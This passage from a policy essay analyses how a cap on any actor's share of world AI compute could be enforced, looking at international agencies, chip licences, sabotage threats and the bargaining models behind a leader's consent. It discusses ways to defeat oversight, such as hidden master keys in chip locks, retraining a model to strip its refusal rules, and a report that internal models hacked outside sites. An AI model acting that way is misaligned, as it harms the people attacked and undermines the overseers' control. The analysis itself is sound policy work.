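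The Commission approved Baruch's principles on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council stopped the plan from going further. The plan is a poor test of whether a central enforcer can work, because nobody ever set one up and because Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, which Gromyko said decades later he was certain Stalin would not have given up. The episode is better evidence of what a weaker rival will object to. China could make most of the same complaints about an AI agency in which American allies had a majority.

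Under the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, the international agency would have spread its atomic plants among countries so that no country would be left with all of them if the agency collapsed. An AI agency enforcing a share cap could likewise keep no more than a third of its compute in any one country. But a host country that seized a working data centre might be able to use it within days, while making a bomb with a seized atomic plant would have taken months.

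### An agency its members could switch off

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a proposal addressed mainly to European governments, would openly exempt the enforcer from any cap. The enforcer, an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources, would gather most of the world's frontier compute into a few closely monitored sites. At first it would have a strong executive like that of the European Coal and Steel Community, which pooled six countries' coal and steel industries in the 1950s. It could use advanced AI only for limited purposes, such as making AI safer and building defences. Later it would return more compute to states, under quotas that reflected population and need.

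The organisation would punish violators by cutting them off from its most advanced models, then from all its advanced models, and finally from general computing. Harsher penalties would need more votes. Member states could also act against the organisation itself. A minority of perhaps 30% could switch off its data centres remotely. As a last resort, countries with suitable missiles could destroy the data centres, which would be far from cities for that reason.

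This answers the dilemma, because the members would need only enough power to break the organisation's machines, which is much less than they would need to match them. But the threshold for using the switches is hard to choose. With ten members and a 30% rule, any three could shut down a dangerous project even if the other seven were protecting it. If those three had hidden chips of their own, they could also switch off everyone else's and be left with the only working AI. A 60% rule would make that harder, but five members that had captured the organisation could then block a shutdown.

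The threat of missiles might not last either. The organisation would use its AI to develop cyber-defences and weapons that favour the defender. It would have to share this technology with its members, but if someone captured the organisation, the new leaders could keep the best defences for themselves and use them to protect the data centres. Even while the threat lasted, countries without long-range missiles would have to rely on those that had them.

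### A joint American and Chinese laboratory

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes a laboratory meant to make secret development pointless. The United States and China would merge two of their most successful AI companies and give the new laboratory the best researchers and the world's largest stock of compute. Each country would get its own version of the laboratory's model, adapted to its political values. If the two countries only promised to share their models, either might secretly keep a better one for itself. Neither would need to worry about that as long as the joint laboratory had the best AI in the world.

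The laboratory would have no obvious way to punish the two governments that own it. If they controlled it equally, neither could use it against the other, and a government that left would probably keep a copy of the model and any chips on its territory. The arrangement therefore works only while the laboratory stays ahead and both governments want to remain in it.

Goldstein and Salib recognise that equal models aren't enough if one country can run 10,000 times as many copies. They would therefore split inference compute, the capacity used to run finished models, roughly equally between the two countries. If the countries divided all their present AI compute equally, each would have about 41% of the world total. The gap between them would be much smaller, but both would still be above a one-third cap. If they colluded, they could dominate everyone else, and no other country would have a say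 in the laboratory. Both would also run versions of one base model, so anyone who hid a loyalty in it might influence AI systems on 82% of the world's compute.

### Dividing the enforcer's powers

Enforcement involves finding suspected violations, judging them and imposing penalties, such as withholding chips or using force, but one body need not do all three. The UN Security Council's *Security Council Official Records* (1947) show, for instance, that in February 1947 Gromyko accepted that an inspection body could make some decisions by majority, but insisted that sanctions needed the agreement of all five great powers. Any great power that cheated could then have blocked its own punishment. Majority decisions on inspection might still have helped expose cheating, though Gromyko opposed unlimited access for inspectors. He had also dismissed American claims for inspection as greatly exaggerated,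 according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*.

| Powers in one body | What a captor could do | Does this recreate the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Give an attacker the location of every data centre | No |
| Inspect and judge | Accuse rivals falsely and clear friends | Only if others punish whomever it names |
| Judge and withhold chips | Stop any actor's compute from growing | Yes, while world compute is growing fast |
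| Withhold chips when a separate court approves | Ignore the court or quietly supply friends | Partly |
| Use its own force against the strongest actor | Overpower anyone | Yes, even if another body does the judging |

Withholding new chips could be a severe penalty. Suppose an actor with a third of the world's compute gets no new chips while everyone else's stock keeps growing 3.3-fold a year. Its share would fall to 13% after one year and 4% after two. The enforcer could do this without owning any AI chips, provided it controlled deliveries from the factories. The enforcer would then escape the original dilemma, but an agency that could do this to anyone at will would dominate them in Pettit's sense. The penalty would be much weaker if growth slowed to 20% a year, since the actor would still have 29% after one year. It would hardly affect a country that made its own advanced chips.

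Force is harder to keep separate from the other powers. An army that can defeat the strongest violator can also ignore the court that is meant to authorise its attacks. The court's authority would be more secure if the army consisted of national units that governments could recall, but the agency would then depend on those governments whenever it needed to fight.

### Restraints inside the enforcer

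Split keys would prevent the agency from withholding chips or using force unless several people agreed. Suppose there are seven keyholders, any five can act, and an outsider has a 10% chance of corrupting each one, independently. The chance of corrupting at least five is about one in 5,700. But corrupting three is enough to stop the agency from acting, and the chance of corrupting at least three is about 2.6%. The keys provide no protection if five keyholders collude, and whoever builds the locks could capture the whole system by including a hidden master key.

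Requiring a supermajority of governments involves the same trade-off between misuse and paralysis. Weighting the votes by compute would be a mistake, because under a two-thirds rule an actor that had cheated its way to 34% of compute could block its own punishment. Drafters could bar the accused from voting, but in a world of three powers the other two could then collude to convict it. With more members, a rich state could control the vote by buying the support of poorer ones.

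Rotating the staff would make it harder for an outsider to keep control of the agency, since the outsider would have to bribe or threaten each new group of officials. But rotation would give the officials' own governments more influence over them, because most would expect to return home and continue their careers. Officials who colluded might also need only a few months to seize power, well within a normal term. And if one AI model did most of the agency's work, whoever could retrain it would control the agency no matter how often the staff changed.

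An enforcer with no compute of its own would find it hard to overpower anyone, but it might also struggle to understand what it was inspecting, which is why Baruch wanted his Authority to lead the world in knowledge. If it rented compute, its supplier could spy on it or shut it down, and suppliers acting together could deny it compute altogether. Letting it own a small amount might be a reasonable compromise. One percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 was about 200,000 H100-equivalents. An enforcer with that much would be far weaker than an actor with nearly 7 million, but it could still do serious research in secret, so it should have to publish its methods.

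Courts could protect an actor from a false accusation, but a careful hearing takes time. One solution is to let the agency stop chip deliveries for 30 days and require a court's approval for anything longer. At today's growth rate, a wrongly accused actor with a third of the total would fall to about 31%, which it could probably make up later. Whoever appointed the judges could capture the court, and if the judges colluded with the agency, the agency's victims would have no legal remedy. Even an honest court would need help from member states if the agency ignored its rulings.

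## Can capped actors enforce the limit on one another?

Capped actors might be able to enforce the limit without a central authority, because together they can outweigh a violator. If one actor reaches 40% of the world's AI-enabled power, the others still hold 60%, and none of them has to exceed the cap to stop it. But their combined strength only helps if they detect the breach, agree that it is one, and act before the violator's lead becomes decisive.

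Suppose inspectors need 20 days to confirm a breach, and governments need 15 more to agree on a response and 10 to carry it out. A 45-day response would be fast enough if the violator needed a year to get too far ahead to be stopped. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that the time available would shrink as chips accumulated. Plan A pauses software progress while the world keeps adding chips, so a burst of AI progress that would have taken a year at the start might take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A share cap doesn't limit the total either, so its enforcers could face the same problem.

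### Will the others act together?

In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), the political scientist Barry Weingast treats limits on rulers as a coordination problem among citizens. Rulers respect the limits only if doing so is in their interest, which it will be if citizens are ready to resist together. Capped actors would face much the same problem in resisting one that exceeded its cap.

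Suppose A breaches the cap, and B and C can stop it only if both resist. If both do, each loses 1 unit. Otherwise the breach stands and each loses 4, plus another 1 if it resisted alone. B should therefore resist only if it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that C will too. If five outsiders facing the same losses all had to resist, and each decided independently, each would need to be about 71% sure that any given one of the others would resist.

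A clear limit makes that confidence easier to reach. If the limit is one third of all H100-equivalents, B and C can apply the same test, and each knows that the other can. Under a rule that nobody may become dangerously powerful, C can always say it isn't sure yet, and B has to allow for that before committing itself.

Clarity doesn't help when the outsiders want different things, and A has an incentive to divide them. In the example, A gains the 8 that B and C lose. C is only 3 better off if it helps to stop A, so A can pay it 3.5 to stay out and keep 4.5. A could also harm only B, and C would then have no reason to resist unless it thought it had more than a 25% chance of being next.

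The opposite problem, free-riding, arises when there are more than enough enforcers. If A has 34% and three others have 22% each, any two of the others can outmatch A, so each would rather leave the job to the other two. *Self-Enforcing Federalism* (de Figueiredo and Weingast, 1997) describes a similar pair of dangers in federal states, where the national government may overwhelm its members or the members may fail to cooperate. A cap without a central enforcer avoids the first danger but is more exposed to the second.

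### Sabotage

The enforcers could threaten to wreck a violator's AI projects. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a version of this in 2025 under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. According to *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* (2026), they argue that a big enough lead in AI would let one state dominate its rivals, and that data centres are expensive, exposed and slow to replace. They therefore expect rivals to sabotage any project that threatens to get too far ahead, and states that foresee this to develop AI only on terms the others accept.

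A rival could start with spying and cyberattacks that corrupt a training run or shut down a data centre's cooling. These methods become less effective over time, because each attack reveals a weakness that the victim can fix. The next step is missile strikes. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to say in advance which acts would provoke which response, and to build data centres far from cities.

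*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* uses a quantitative model to estimate how long missile strikes would delay a country from reaching superintelligence. The model projects each country's compute and algorithmic progress, then removes the chips and factories that an attack would destroy. Destroying 50% to 90% of a country's present compute makes little difference, because much more is due to arrive. Suppose a country has 10 million H100-equivalents, expects to have 33 million in a year, and loses 9 million in an attack. If the 23 million new ones still arrive, it ends the year with 24 million, or 73% of what it had planned.

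Attacks on chip factories cause delays up to nearly ten times as long, but they work best early, before there is much evidence that an attack is necessary. Even the heaviest strikes, which keep destroying new data centres as they open, delay superintelligence by no more than three years if they begin in the last year of its development. The attacked country can also recover much of the loss by seizing its surviving compute and giving it to its leading lab. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan could therefore leave the leading American lab with more compute than it would otherwise have had. This response is a serious drawback for anyone worried about coups, because it puts nearly all of a country's AI under unified control.

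The results are discouraging for anyone who wants to block superintelligence indefinitely, but a share cap is easier to enforce. If A has 40% of the chips and the others have 60%, they can bring A's share down to a third by destroying only a quarter of its chips. They should probably not destroy many more, because if three powers were equal and B and C destroyed all of A's chips, those two would each hold half the total and breach the cap themselves.

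Some countries are also far more able to carry out sabotage than others. The model's author considers a disabling Chinese strike on American compute almost infeasible, because China would have to hit more targets than the United States would, with forces less able to reach them. The threat of sabotage would therefore be weakest against the United States, the country a cap would restrict most.

### Putting data centres within a rival's reach

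Plan A is meant to remove that inequality by making both sides easy to hurt. Under its "mutually assured compute destruction", the United States and China could each destroy the data centres the other built after the deal. Kokotajlo described two methods to 80,000 Hours and would use both. The first is a kill switch, under which American chips would need a regular code from China to keep working and Chinese chips would need one from the United States.

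The second method, a backup in case someone hacks the codes, is to build each side's new data centres within the other's reach. The United States would build in a country such as Mongolia, close to China, and China would build in one such as Canada. If the deal collapsed, each side could seize the other's sites, though the staff would presumably destroy the chips first. Kokotajlo prefers this to missile strikes on Virginia. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan treats host countries as convenient locations when they have interests of their own. Kokotajlo answers that another country can replace any that refuses, and that a host might want money, a view into the data centres or part ownership of them.

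Forethought doubts that anyone would carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that launches missiles expects missiles in return, whereas here the country enforcing the deal is the one that expects retaliation. If the United States cheats, China keeps its own data centres by doing nothing and loses them if it destroys the American ones. A cheat with working chip factories and robots could soon rebuild, so Plan A puts those where the rival could destroy them too. Forethought concludes that carrying out the threat would mean destroying most of the physical economy.

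Kokotajlo accepts that destroying compute would cause enormous losses, and thinks it should, because otherwise governments would threaten it over tariffs. He wants governments to use it only to prevent something worse, and to handle lesser disputes through ordinary diplomacy. He also concedes that a future president might call the other governments' bluff. He argues that they would hold back only if they thought things would probably turn out fine, and that the world would still have had several calmer years than it is heading for now. This is a fair argument for Plan A over no deal, but it depends on governments judging the danger correctly, and he names mistaken approval by regulators as his greatest worry.

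A penalty that would wreck the world economy is poorly suited to enforcing a share cap. Nobody would impose it because a rival had gone from 33% to 34%, or from 34% to 35%, so an actor that understood this could reach half of all AI-enabled power in small steps.

In Plan A, each country keeps its pre-deal quantity of compute in storage that the other side can't reach, so this compute would survive the destruction of the rest. Forethought gives the split of all compute in 2040 as 35% for the United States, 20% for China and 45% for everyone else, which is close to what a one-third cap would allow. The split of the protected compute is 80%, 8% and 12%. Carrying out the threat would therefore restore the American dominance that a cap is meant to end. A capped version of the plan would have to divide the protected chips by the same rule as the rest.

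### A threat without a procedure

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a July 2026 critique, faults Plan A for having no procedure for disputes. It points out that agreements normally narrow what the parties may bargain over. The World Trade Organization's dispute system, for instance, is supposed to produce different results from a contest of strength. The critic asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". The omission may not be an accident, since any procedure the United States liked would tend to be unacceptable to China, and vice versa.

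The critic adds in the comments that the trigger is ambiguous. Radar can show that missiles are in the air, and each side knows the other can see them, but experts would disagree about whether a training method is about to produce runaway AI. A government that doubts the threat will ever stop dangerous AI will also start to wonder what else a rival might use the threat for.

China might, for example, destroy everyone's compute because it would lose less. Suppose one country's economy is worth 100 and depends on AI for 60 of that, while its rival's is worth 80 and depends on AI for 20. If both lose their AI, the first has 40 left and the second has 60. The weaker country could therefore become the stronger one by destroying everyone's compute, even if nobody had broken the deal. China, in turn, might fear that an unstable American president would do the same on impulse.

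One of Plan A's writers replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one. He or she said that open research plus the threat of destruction would improve on the present even if governments had to improvise case by case. In the interview, Kokotajlo gave some reasons to expect this improvising to go tolerably well: the public would see research logs in real time, and rival companies would have a strong incentive to point out what a regulator had missed.

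This is a stronger answer to the claim that Plan A is worse than nothing than to the critic's main point, that governments won't sign. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* itself rates a breakdown of the deal as a bigger risk than secret projects. A numerical cap would make the trigger less ambiguous, because inspectors can count chips more easily than experts can agree about a training method, but it would do nothing to stop a government from using the threat for other ends.

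### Chips that need a rival's permission

Plan A's kill switch is a simple form of operating licence, a type of design that Aarne and Petrie (2025) examine in detail in *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees". Each AI chip would carry a second processor that checks whether the chip has a valid licence, with a signature that outsiders can't forge. When the licence runs out, the chip locks. If each bloc of states has to approve the others' licences, each can disable much of the others' compute without a military attack. Aarne and Petrie don't expect blocs to do this often, but they expect a bloc that is falling behind to use the possibility as leverage to get the leader to slow down or share its technology.

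A great deal depends on how many signatures a chip needs. With three blocs, the choices are these:

| Signatures needed | Who can switch off a violator's chips | Who can abuse the power |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | Nobody, because the violator signs for itself | Nobody |
| Any two of three | The other two together | Any two against the third |
| All three | Either of the others alone | Any one against everyone |

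A two-of-three rule is the natural choice for a cap because it lets the outsiders act without letting one of them extort everyone else. But Aarne and Petrie point out that, under a similar rule for renewing the chips' software, two blocs could collude to make demands of the third.

Each bloc would also have to trust the lock on the chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two hostile blocs could each supply a security processor for the same chip, which would shut down if the processors disagreed. A weakness that one bloc hid in its processor would then be useless unless the other processor had the same weakness. The worst failure would be a flaw that one government found and kept secret. That government could unlock its own chips and then refuse to sign for anyone else's, using the enforcement system to gain a monopoly.

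They acknowledge that such guarantees would leave many sources of power unequal. One side could still have better algorithms or run more copies of its AI, and limits on armed forces might fail if AI gave one side better strategy, hacking or persuasion without any new weapons. Even if every country had equally good general-purpose AI, other changes could still upset the balance of power. They note that a cap on total data-centre compute wouldn't need special chips, because tracking the supply chain would be enough. Licences would therefore matter to a share cap mainly as a penalty.

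To see whether states would stick to such a deal, Aarne and Petrie compare the value of keeping it, which they set at 1, with the value of cheating. Let W be the value of winning an AI race, d the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and p the chance that whoever cheats first goes on to win. Losing counts as zero. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

W × (1 − d) × p < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the deal and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, the deal holds while p, the violator's chance of winning, is below 74%. If winning is worth twice as much, the limit falls to 56%, slightly above the 50% chance that each of two equal rivals would have. Quick detection keeps p low because the others can start racing too. Aarne and Petrie therefore conclude that deals relying on inspection may be more stable than deals that lock the chips, since the victims of a breach can respond at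 once instead of first having to unlock their chips.

In the model, conquest by a rival is no better than extinction. Most governments would presumably prefer being conquered, and Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that this can make cheating more tempting than the formula implies.

### Growing in step

Actors would also gain less from cheating if they expanded in small, matched steps, each starting only after inspectors confirmed that everyone had completed the last one. Suppose A, B and C each have 7 million H100-equivalents and plan to grow 3.3-fold in a year. If they expand in one step and A installs its chips while B and C wait, A ends up with 62% of the total. With monthly steps, A gets ahead by only one month's growth and reaches 36%. With weekly steps, it reaches 34%.

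The present leader would keep its lead if others only matched it chip for chip, so a cap would at first have to let others add more chips than the leader. If the United States started with 72% of the world total and added one chip for every three that others added, its share would fall to one third once the total had grown 5.6-fold, which would take about 17 months at today's pace.

This arrangement is appealing because the penalty for not building is automatic and easy to impose, since the enforcers only have to decline to approve the next step. However, any actor can stall everyone else by not building, and one that expected to fall behind might do so on purpose. To limit such stalling, the rule could let the others continue after a fixed delay, provided each stayed under the cap. Matched steps also don't address secret gains in algorithms.

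### AI systems that refuse

These mechanisms all act on a violator from outside, but AI systems might also check it from inside by refusing to help, as soldiers and officials sometimes have. Anthropic attempts this in its constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. The version published in January 2026 tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Its few absolute prohibitions include helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. In less extreme cases, Claude is to consider whether those gaining power use a fair process, remain accountable and act openly.

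The rule limits what Claude may do but doesn't require it to stop others. It also covers only Anthropic's general-access models. A government determined to break a cap could train its own AI without such a rule or retrain an open model to remove one. Because copies of one model tend to act alike, a single successful retraining could leave no copy that would object.

A cap could make it easier to design AI models that refuse to help their owners gain too much power. Without one, a model has no obvious reason to object when its owner's share passes one third, since buying more chips is usually lawful. A legal cap would give the model a definite limit to apply. But the same training would have to leave the enforcers' AI willing to help impose a lawful penalty, which a violator would certainly describe as an illegitimate attack.

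Forethought suggests a narrower rule, that AI systems everywhere should refuse to look for ways to defeat the inspections. This seems more practical, because a model can recognise such work more easily than it can judge who is entitled to power. But inspectors need AI to find the same weaknesses so they can fix them.

### When the enforcers collude

Mutual enforcement depends on the enforcers wanting the cap to hold, but two of three powers could gain by falsely accusing the third. Forethought describes how geography could make this worse under Plan A. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres would probably be within American reach and others within Chinese reach. The United States could no longer destroy all of Europe's compute by itself and would have to trust China to destroy the rest. China and Europe could instead race ahead together, and nobody could stop them.

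A commenter on *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that any plan that spreads power has a nearly identical version that also gives extra power to whoever carries it out, and that those people would always do better to choose that version. One reply is that concentration comes in degrees, and that several governments, some of them real democracies, would be much less dangerous than one dictator. Both points seem right, though those governments would still hold power over everyone outside them.

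More enforcers would make collusion harder, but they would also make free-riding and delay more likely. A limited penalty that places little burden on enforcers can ease this trade-off, because they will use it promptly and gain little by misusing it. For instance, if an actor reached 40%, the others could withhold licences for new chips but leave its existing ones running. With everyone else growing 3.3-fold a year, its share would fall back to a third in about three months. If the others feared a breakout sooner than that, they could switch off a quarter of its chips at once and restore them later. An independent panel could certify the chip count.

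Capped actors can enforce the limit on one another without force or a higher authority only if the violator still depends on chips or licences that the others control, and needs longer to break out than they need to respond. A country that makes its own unlocked chips fails the first condition, and an AI developer that can break out in a few days fails the second. In either case, the others would have to rely on missiles and hope that each of them was willing to fire.

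## Why would the leader agree to be limited?

A leader that accepts a cap gives up the chance to control nearly everything but no longer risks ending up with almost nothing. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) uses a simple model to work out when that is a good trade.

The United States and China each start with 10 units of resources. If they race, one gains a decisive strategic advantage and ends up with 10,000 units, while the other is left with 1. Both value resources logarithmically, so every tenfold increase is worth the same. On a base-10 scale, winning is worth 4 and losing is worth 0, so a power with probability p of winning values the race at 4p. At even odds, the race is worth 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. An equal split would give each power 5,000 units, fifty times as much.

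The equal split is worth log₁₀ 5,000, or about 3.70, to each power. Racing is worth 4p to a power whose chance of winning is p, so that power prefers the split if p is below about 92%. Its rival's chance is 1 − p, so the rival prefers the split if p is above about 8%. Both prefer the split when p is between those two figures.

A limit of one third is slightly harder to accept. It leaves a power with 3,333 units, worth 3.52, so the power accepts only if its chance of winning is below about 88%. If the same limit binds both powers, the remaining third goes to the rest of the world, which gets nothing in the model's race.

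These results depend heavily on the assumption that powers value resources logarithmically. If twice the resources are instead twice as good, the race is worth 10,000p + (1 − p) units to a power, and the two powers' expectations add up to 10,001. They have only 10,000 to share, so a deal creates no surplus. The table also includes an intermediate case, where a power values resources by their square root.

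| How a power values resources | Accepts half if its odds are below | Accepts a third if its odds are below |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmically | 92% | 88% |
| By their square root | 70% | 57% |
| Linearly | 50% | 33% |

The answer also depends on how bad losing would be. If the loser kept 100 units instead of 1, a power with logarithmic values would accept a third only if its chance of winning was below 76%. If the loser kept 1,000, the threshold would fall to 52%. An American president who expects a defeated United States to stay rich and independent has much less reason to accept a guaranteed share.

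Nobody knows the real odds, but a crude estimate is each country's share of the compute that the United States and China hold between them. The United States has 72% of the world's compute and China has 10%, so the United States would have odds of about 88%. That is almost exactly the point at which it would stop accepting a one-third share.

### Why waiting is expensive

Forethought argues that both sides gain by settling early. It measures the surplus from a deal as the total resources minus the smallest guaranteed amount each side would accept. The surplus is 98% of the total when the odds are even, 60% when one side has a 90% chance of winning, and 9% when it has a 99% chance.

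Suppose the leader's odds are 80% today and will be either 65% or 95% in a year, with equal probability. The surplus is about 8,400 units now but will average 6,600 in a year. The leader would accept a one-third share today, but it will want at least 63% if its odds rise to 95%.

If the terms are fixed, the leader can still do better by holding out, so the weaker side has to offer it something extra to settle now. That extra can't be compute above the share cap, so the weaker side would have to offer something else, such as trade concessions or a slower timetable for reducing the leader's share to a third.

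### Would real leaders see it this way?

In the model, both powers agree on the odds. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) explains why rivals often disagree. War harms both sides, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. But each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and each can get better terms by exaggerating. If both powers believed they had a 95% chance of winning, each would demand 63% of the total, and no split could satisfy both. AI makes bluffing easy because laboratories keep their best models to themselves.

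China may not expect to lose the AI race. A critic of AI Futures Project's Plan A puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and notes that China leads in areas including electricity, batteries, drones and industrial robots. One of the plan's writers conceded that a confident China would have less reason to want a deal, but added that the United States would then have more. This doubt is less damaging to a share cap than to Plan A. In the model, China would refuse a one-third share only if it put its odds of winning above 88%, and a one-third limit would let it more than triple its present share. It would probably object more to the inspections than to the limit.

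Logarithmic values are plausible for a government that mainly wants its people to be safe and prosperous, since most of what it wants requires far less than all the world's resources. They don't fit a ruler who wants one ideology to prevail everywhere, or one who would enjoy the glory of a win while others suffered the consequences of a loss. If the actor is an AI system, its makers might be able to choose its attitude to risk. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends training systems that would take a sure $40 over a 50% chance of $100. Such a system should be easier to satisfy with a modest share.

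The model also assumes that the powers can divide what they are competing for. They can divide chips, but only one of them can be the strongest. Fearon doubts that this sort of problem often explains wars, because states can compensate each other, take turns or even draw lots. Powell (2006) goes further in *War as a Commitment Problem*, arguing that even when the prize can't be split, there are agreements both sides prefer to fighting. The difficulty is getting them to keep the agreement, because if two powers drew lots for supremacy, the loser would still have reason to fight.

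### Promises that have to survive victory

Powell traces several kinds of war to a large, rapid shift in power that makes today's promises worthless. Suppose two states are dividing 100 units, and a war would destroy 20 and leave the rest to the winner. At even odds, each state can expect 40 from fighting now. But one of them is declining, and in two years its chance of winning will be only 10%, so it would then have to settle for as little as 8. To avoid a war today, the rising state would promise it 45 permanently. But once the rising state is dominant, nothing will stop it from cutting the 45 to 8. The declining state foresees this, so it may attack while it still has an even chance.

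A share cap could create this problem for the leader as well as for its rivals. Powell also considers bargaining over things that affect future bargaining power, such as Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967, and compute is clearly one of these things. If the United States gave up chips until it held a third of the total, it would be less able to resist a later demand to go down to a quarter. Small matched steps and penalties that the other parties can impose would help, but a leader has to believe in them before it gives anything up. Forethought is "fairly unsure" that such a deal is possible, though more hopeful than not.

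Inspections can't fully solve this, because they create risks for the inspected state. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020) argue that a deal needs enough transparency to reveal cheating, but that the same transparency may expose the inspected state's weaknesses to a rival. If no level of inspection can reveal cheating without exposing too much, the states keep arming even though both would prefer a deal. An inspector who counts American chips also learns where the data centres are, and one who audits what the chips are running may learn how the best models are made. Friedman likewise warns that the parties to Plan A would have to trust one another not to use inspections for spying. The leader has the most secrets to lose, which is another reason to count chips without inspecting their workloads.

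### What else might persuade a leader

Fear of losing control over AI could give the leader a stronger reason to accept a limit than fear of a rival. Suppose a race might end in a catastrophe that leaves both powers with 1 unit. With logarithmic values, a power otherwise certain to win would accept a guaranteed one-third share if it put the chance of catastrophe above 12%. With linear values, it would accept only if it put that chance above 67%.

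Some evidence suggests that this fear is growing. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the American think tank Center for American Progress, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in July 2026 that internal models had hacked other organisations' sites. It suggests that the Chinese Communist Party also has a selfish reason to worry, since a rogue AI that caused nationwide chaos could threaten its rule. The Party probably fears an American laboratory's mistakes more than those of its own companies.

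A share cap wouldn't slow AI down, so this fear gives the leader only an indirect reason to accept one. A leader that wanted a slowdown would need its rivals to slow down too, and they might ask for a cap in return. In September 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected a pause because "the Chinese won't pause". If he meant it, a Chinese offer to slow down would have some value to Washington.

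Saving money is a weaker motive for accepting a cap than it was for the naval powers in 1922. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), estimates that America's largest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or about 2% of the country's GDP. But it also estimates that a 100-megawatt data centre with recent chips earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. A government that capped its companies' compute would give up that income and the taxes on it.

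Domestic opponents of a government might want a cap as insurance against its abuse of power. The model's deal looks best to two parties that each expect to be in office half the time, though a limit on the armed AI a president commands would protect them better than a cap on compute. Other domestic opponents could block a cap. Friedman points out that an American president would need the Senate's consent for a formal treaty, and would have to deal with Congress over money and the courts over property.

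### Keeping the lead and promising restraint

A leader might try to reassure its rivals without giving up its lead. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could credibly promise not to threaten other countries' survival even if it gained a decisive strategic advantage. They want the United States to do this in its own interest, because a rival that expected the worst might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war.

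The leader's promise not to dominate is hard to make believable because the temptation to break it grows with the leader's power, and the people in charge may change or change their minds. Suppose an aggressive government values dominating the world at 1,000 and would lose 100 in reputation by breaking its word. It would make the promise, then break it once it was strong enough. Giving up 100 in advance to show good faith wouldn't help either, since an aggressive government would make the same sacrifice to avoid an attack. The promise would be believable only if the penalty for breaking it exceeded 1,000.

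Patell and Guest consider many possible commitments, some of which depend on technology that doesn't exist yet:

| Option | How it would restrain the United States | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public promises and diplomacy | Breaking them would damage its reputation | A dominant state might not care |
| AI models trained to respect other countries' sovereignty | They would refuse to help destroy another state | Training is unreliable, and rivals can't rule out secret models |
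| Stronger congressional control over first strikes and covert action | A president would find it harder to act alone | Voters might not punish a successful attack |
| Escrow | Another country would host American chips and could seize or destroy them | The loss might be too small to matter |
| Active shields | Weapons could fire only in response to an attack | Either side might deceive the sensors |
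| Automatic degradation | Key American systems would lock after an American first strike | A false alarm could be disastrous |

None of these would reassure a rival that was certain the United States would both gain such an advantage and use it. Patell and Guest think real rivals will be much less certain, so partial reassurance could be enough. Suppose a rival rates the harm from a war at 30 and the harm from being overrun at 100, so it attacks if it sees more than a 30% chance of being overrun. It thinks the United States has a 50% chance of gaining the advantage and, having gained it, an 80% chance of using it. The overall chance is then 40%, so the rival attacks. If restraint lowers the 80% to 50%, the overall chance falls to 25% and the rival holds back.

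This makes restraint a serious alternative to a cap, since it might prevent a war while requiring the leader to give up much less. But restraint would have to keep working as the leader grew stronger. Other countries would also still depend on the leader's goodwill, whereas a cap is meant to take away the leader's ability to overrun them.

### Companies face a different choice

The logarithmic model fits companies badly because most investors in a large public company own shares in many others, so they can afford to let each one gamble. Suppose a company has a 40% chance of winning an AI market worth $9 trillion. Its expected winnings are $3.6 trillion, so a diversified investor would want it to turn down a guaranteed third of the market, worth $3 trillion. A founder whose whole fortune is in the company has more reason to take the third. Investors who own all the competitors don't much mind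 which one wins, but they should object to a race that could ruin them all.

Investors would also dislike waiting for rivals to catch up. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a year's delay costs a typical 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million, out of a lifetime value of roughly $10 billion.

A company that limits itself alone loses ground to its competitors. According to the Center for American Progress, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in 2026 urging the American government to support international efforts to pace AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, but neither formally paused. A one-third cap would be easier for companies to accept than a slowdown, at least for now, because no company has reached that limit. The cap would also protect smaller developers from a competitor that tried to buy up or outbuild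 everyone else.

The companies probably couldn't arrange a cap privately, however. Antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to limit their capacity or divide a market, and a private deal on maximum shares of compute would look very much like that. Anthropic has said it wants a mechanism for coordinated pacing that is "lawful" as well as verifiable. Legislation or an explicit antitrust exemption would be a safer basis for a cap.

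Governments may be able to cap the companies without their agreement. In 2026 the United States used export controls to keep Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. But a government that wants to stay ahead of China has little reason to hold back its own best companies. Capping them might not reassure China either. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the capabilities of DeepMind, a Google subsidiary, as an extension of American state power, so three American companies with a quarter of the world's compute each would look to them like one country with three quarters.

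### The case for keeping a democratic lead

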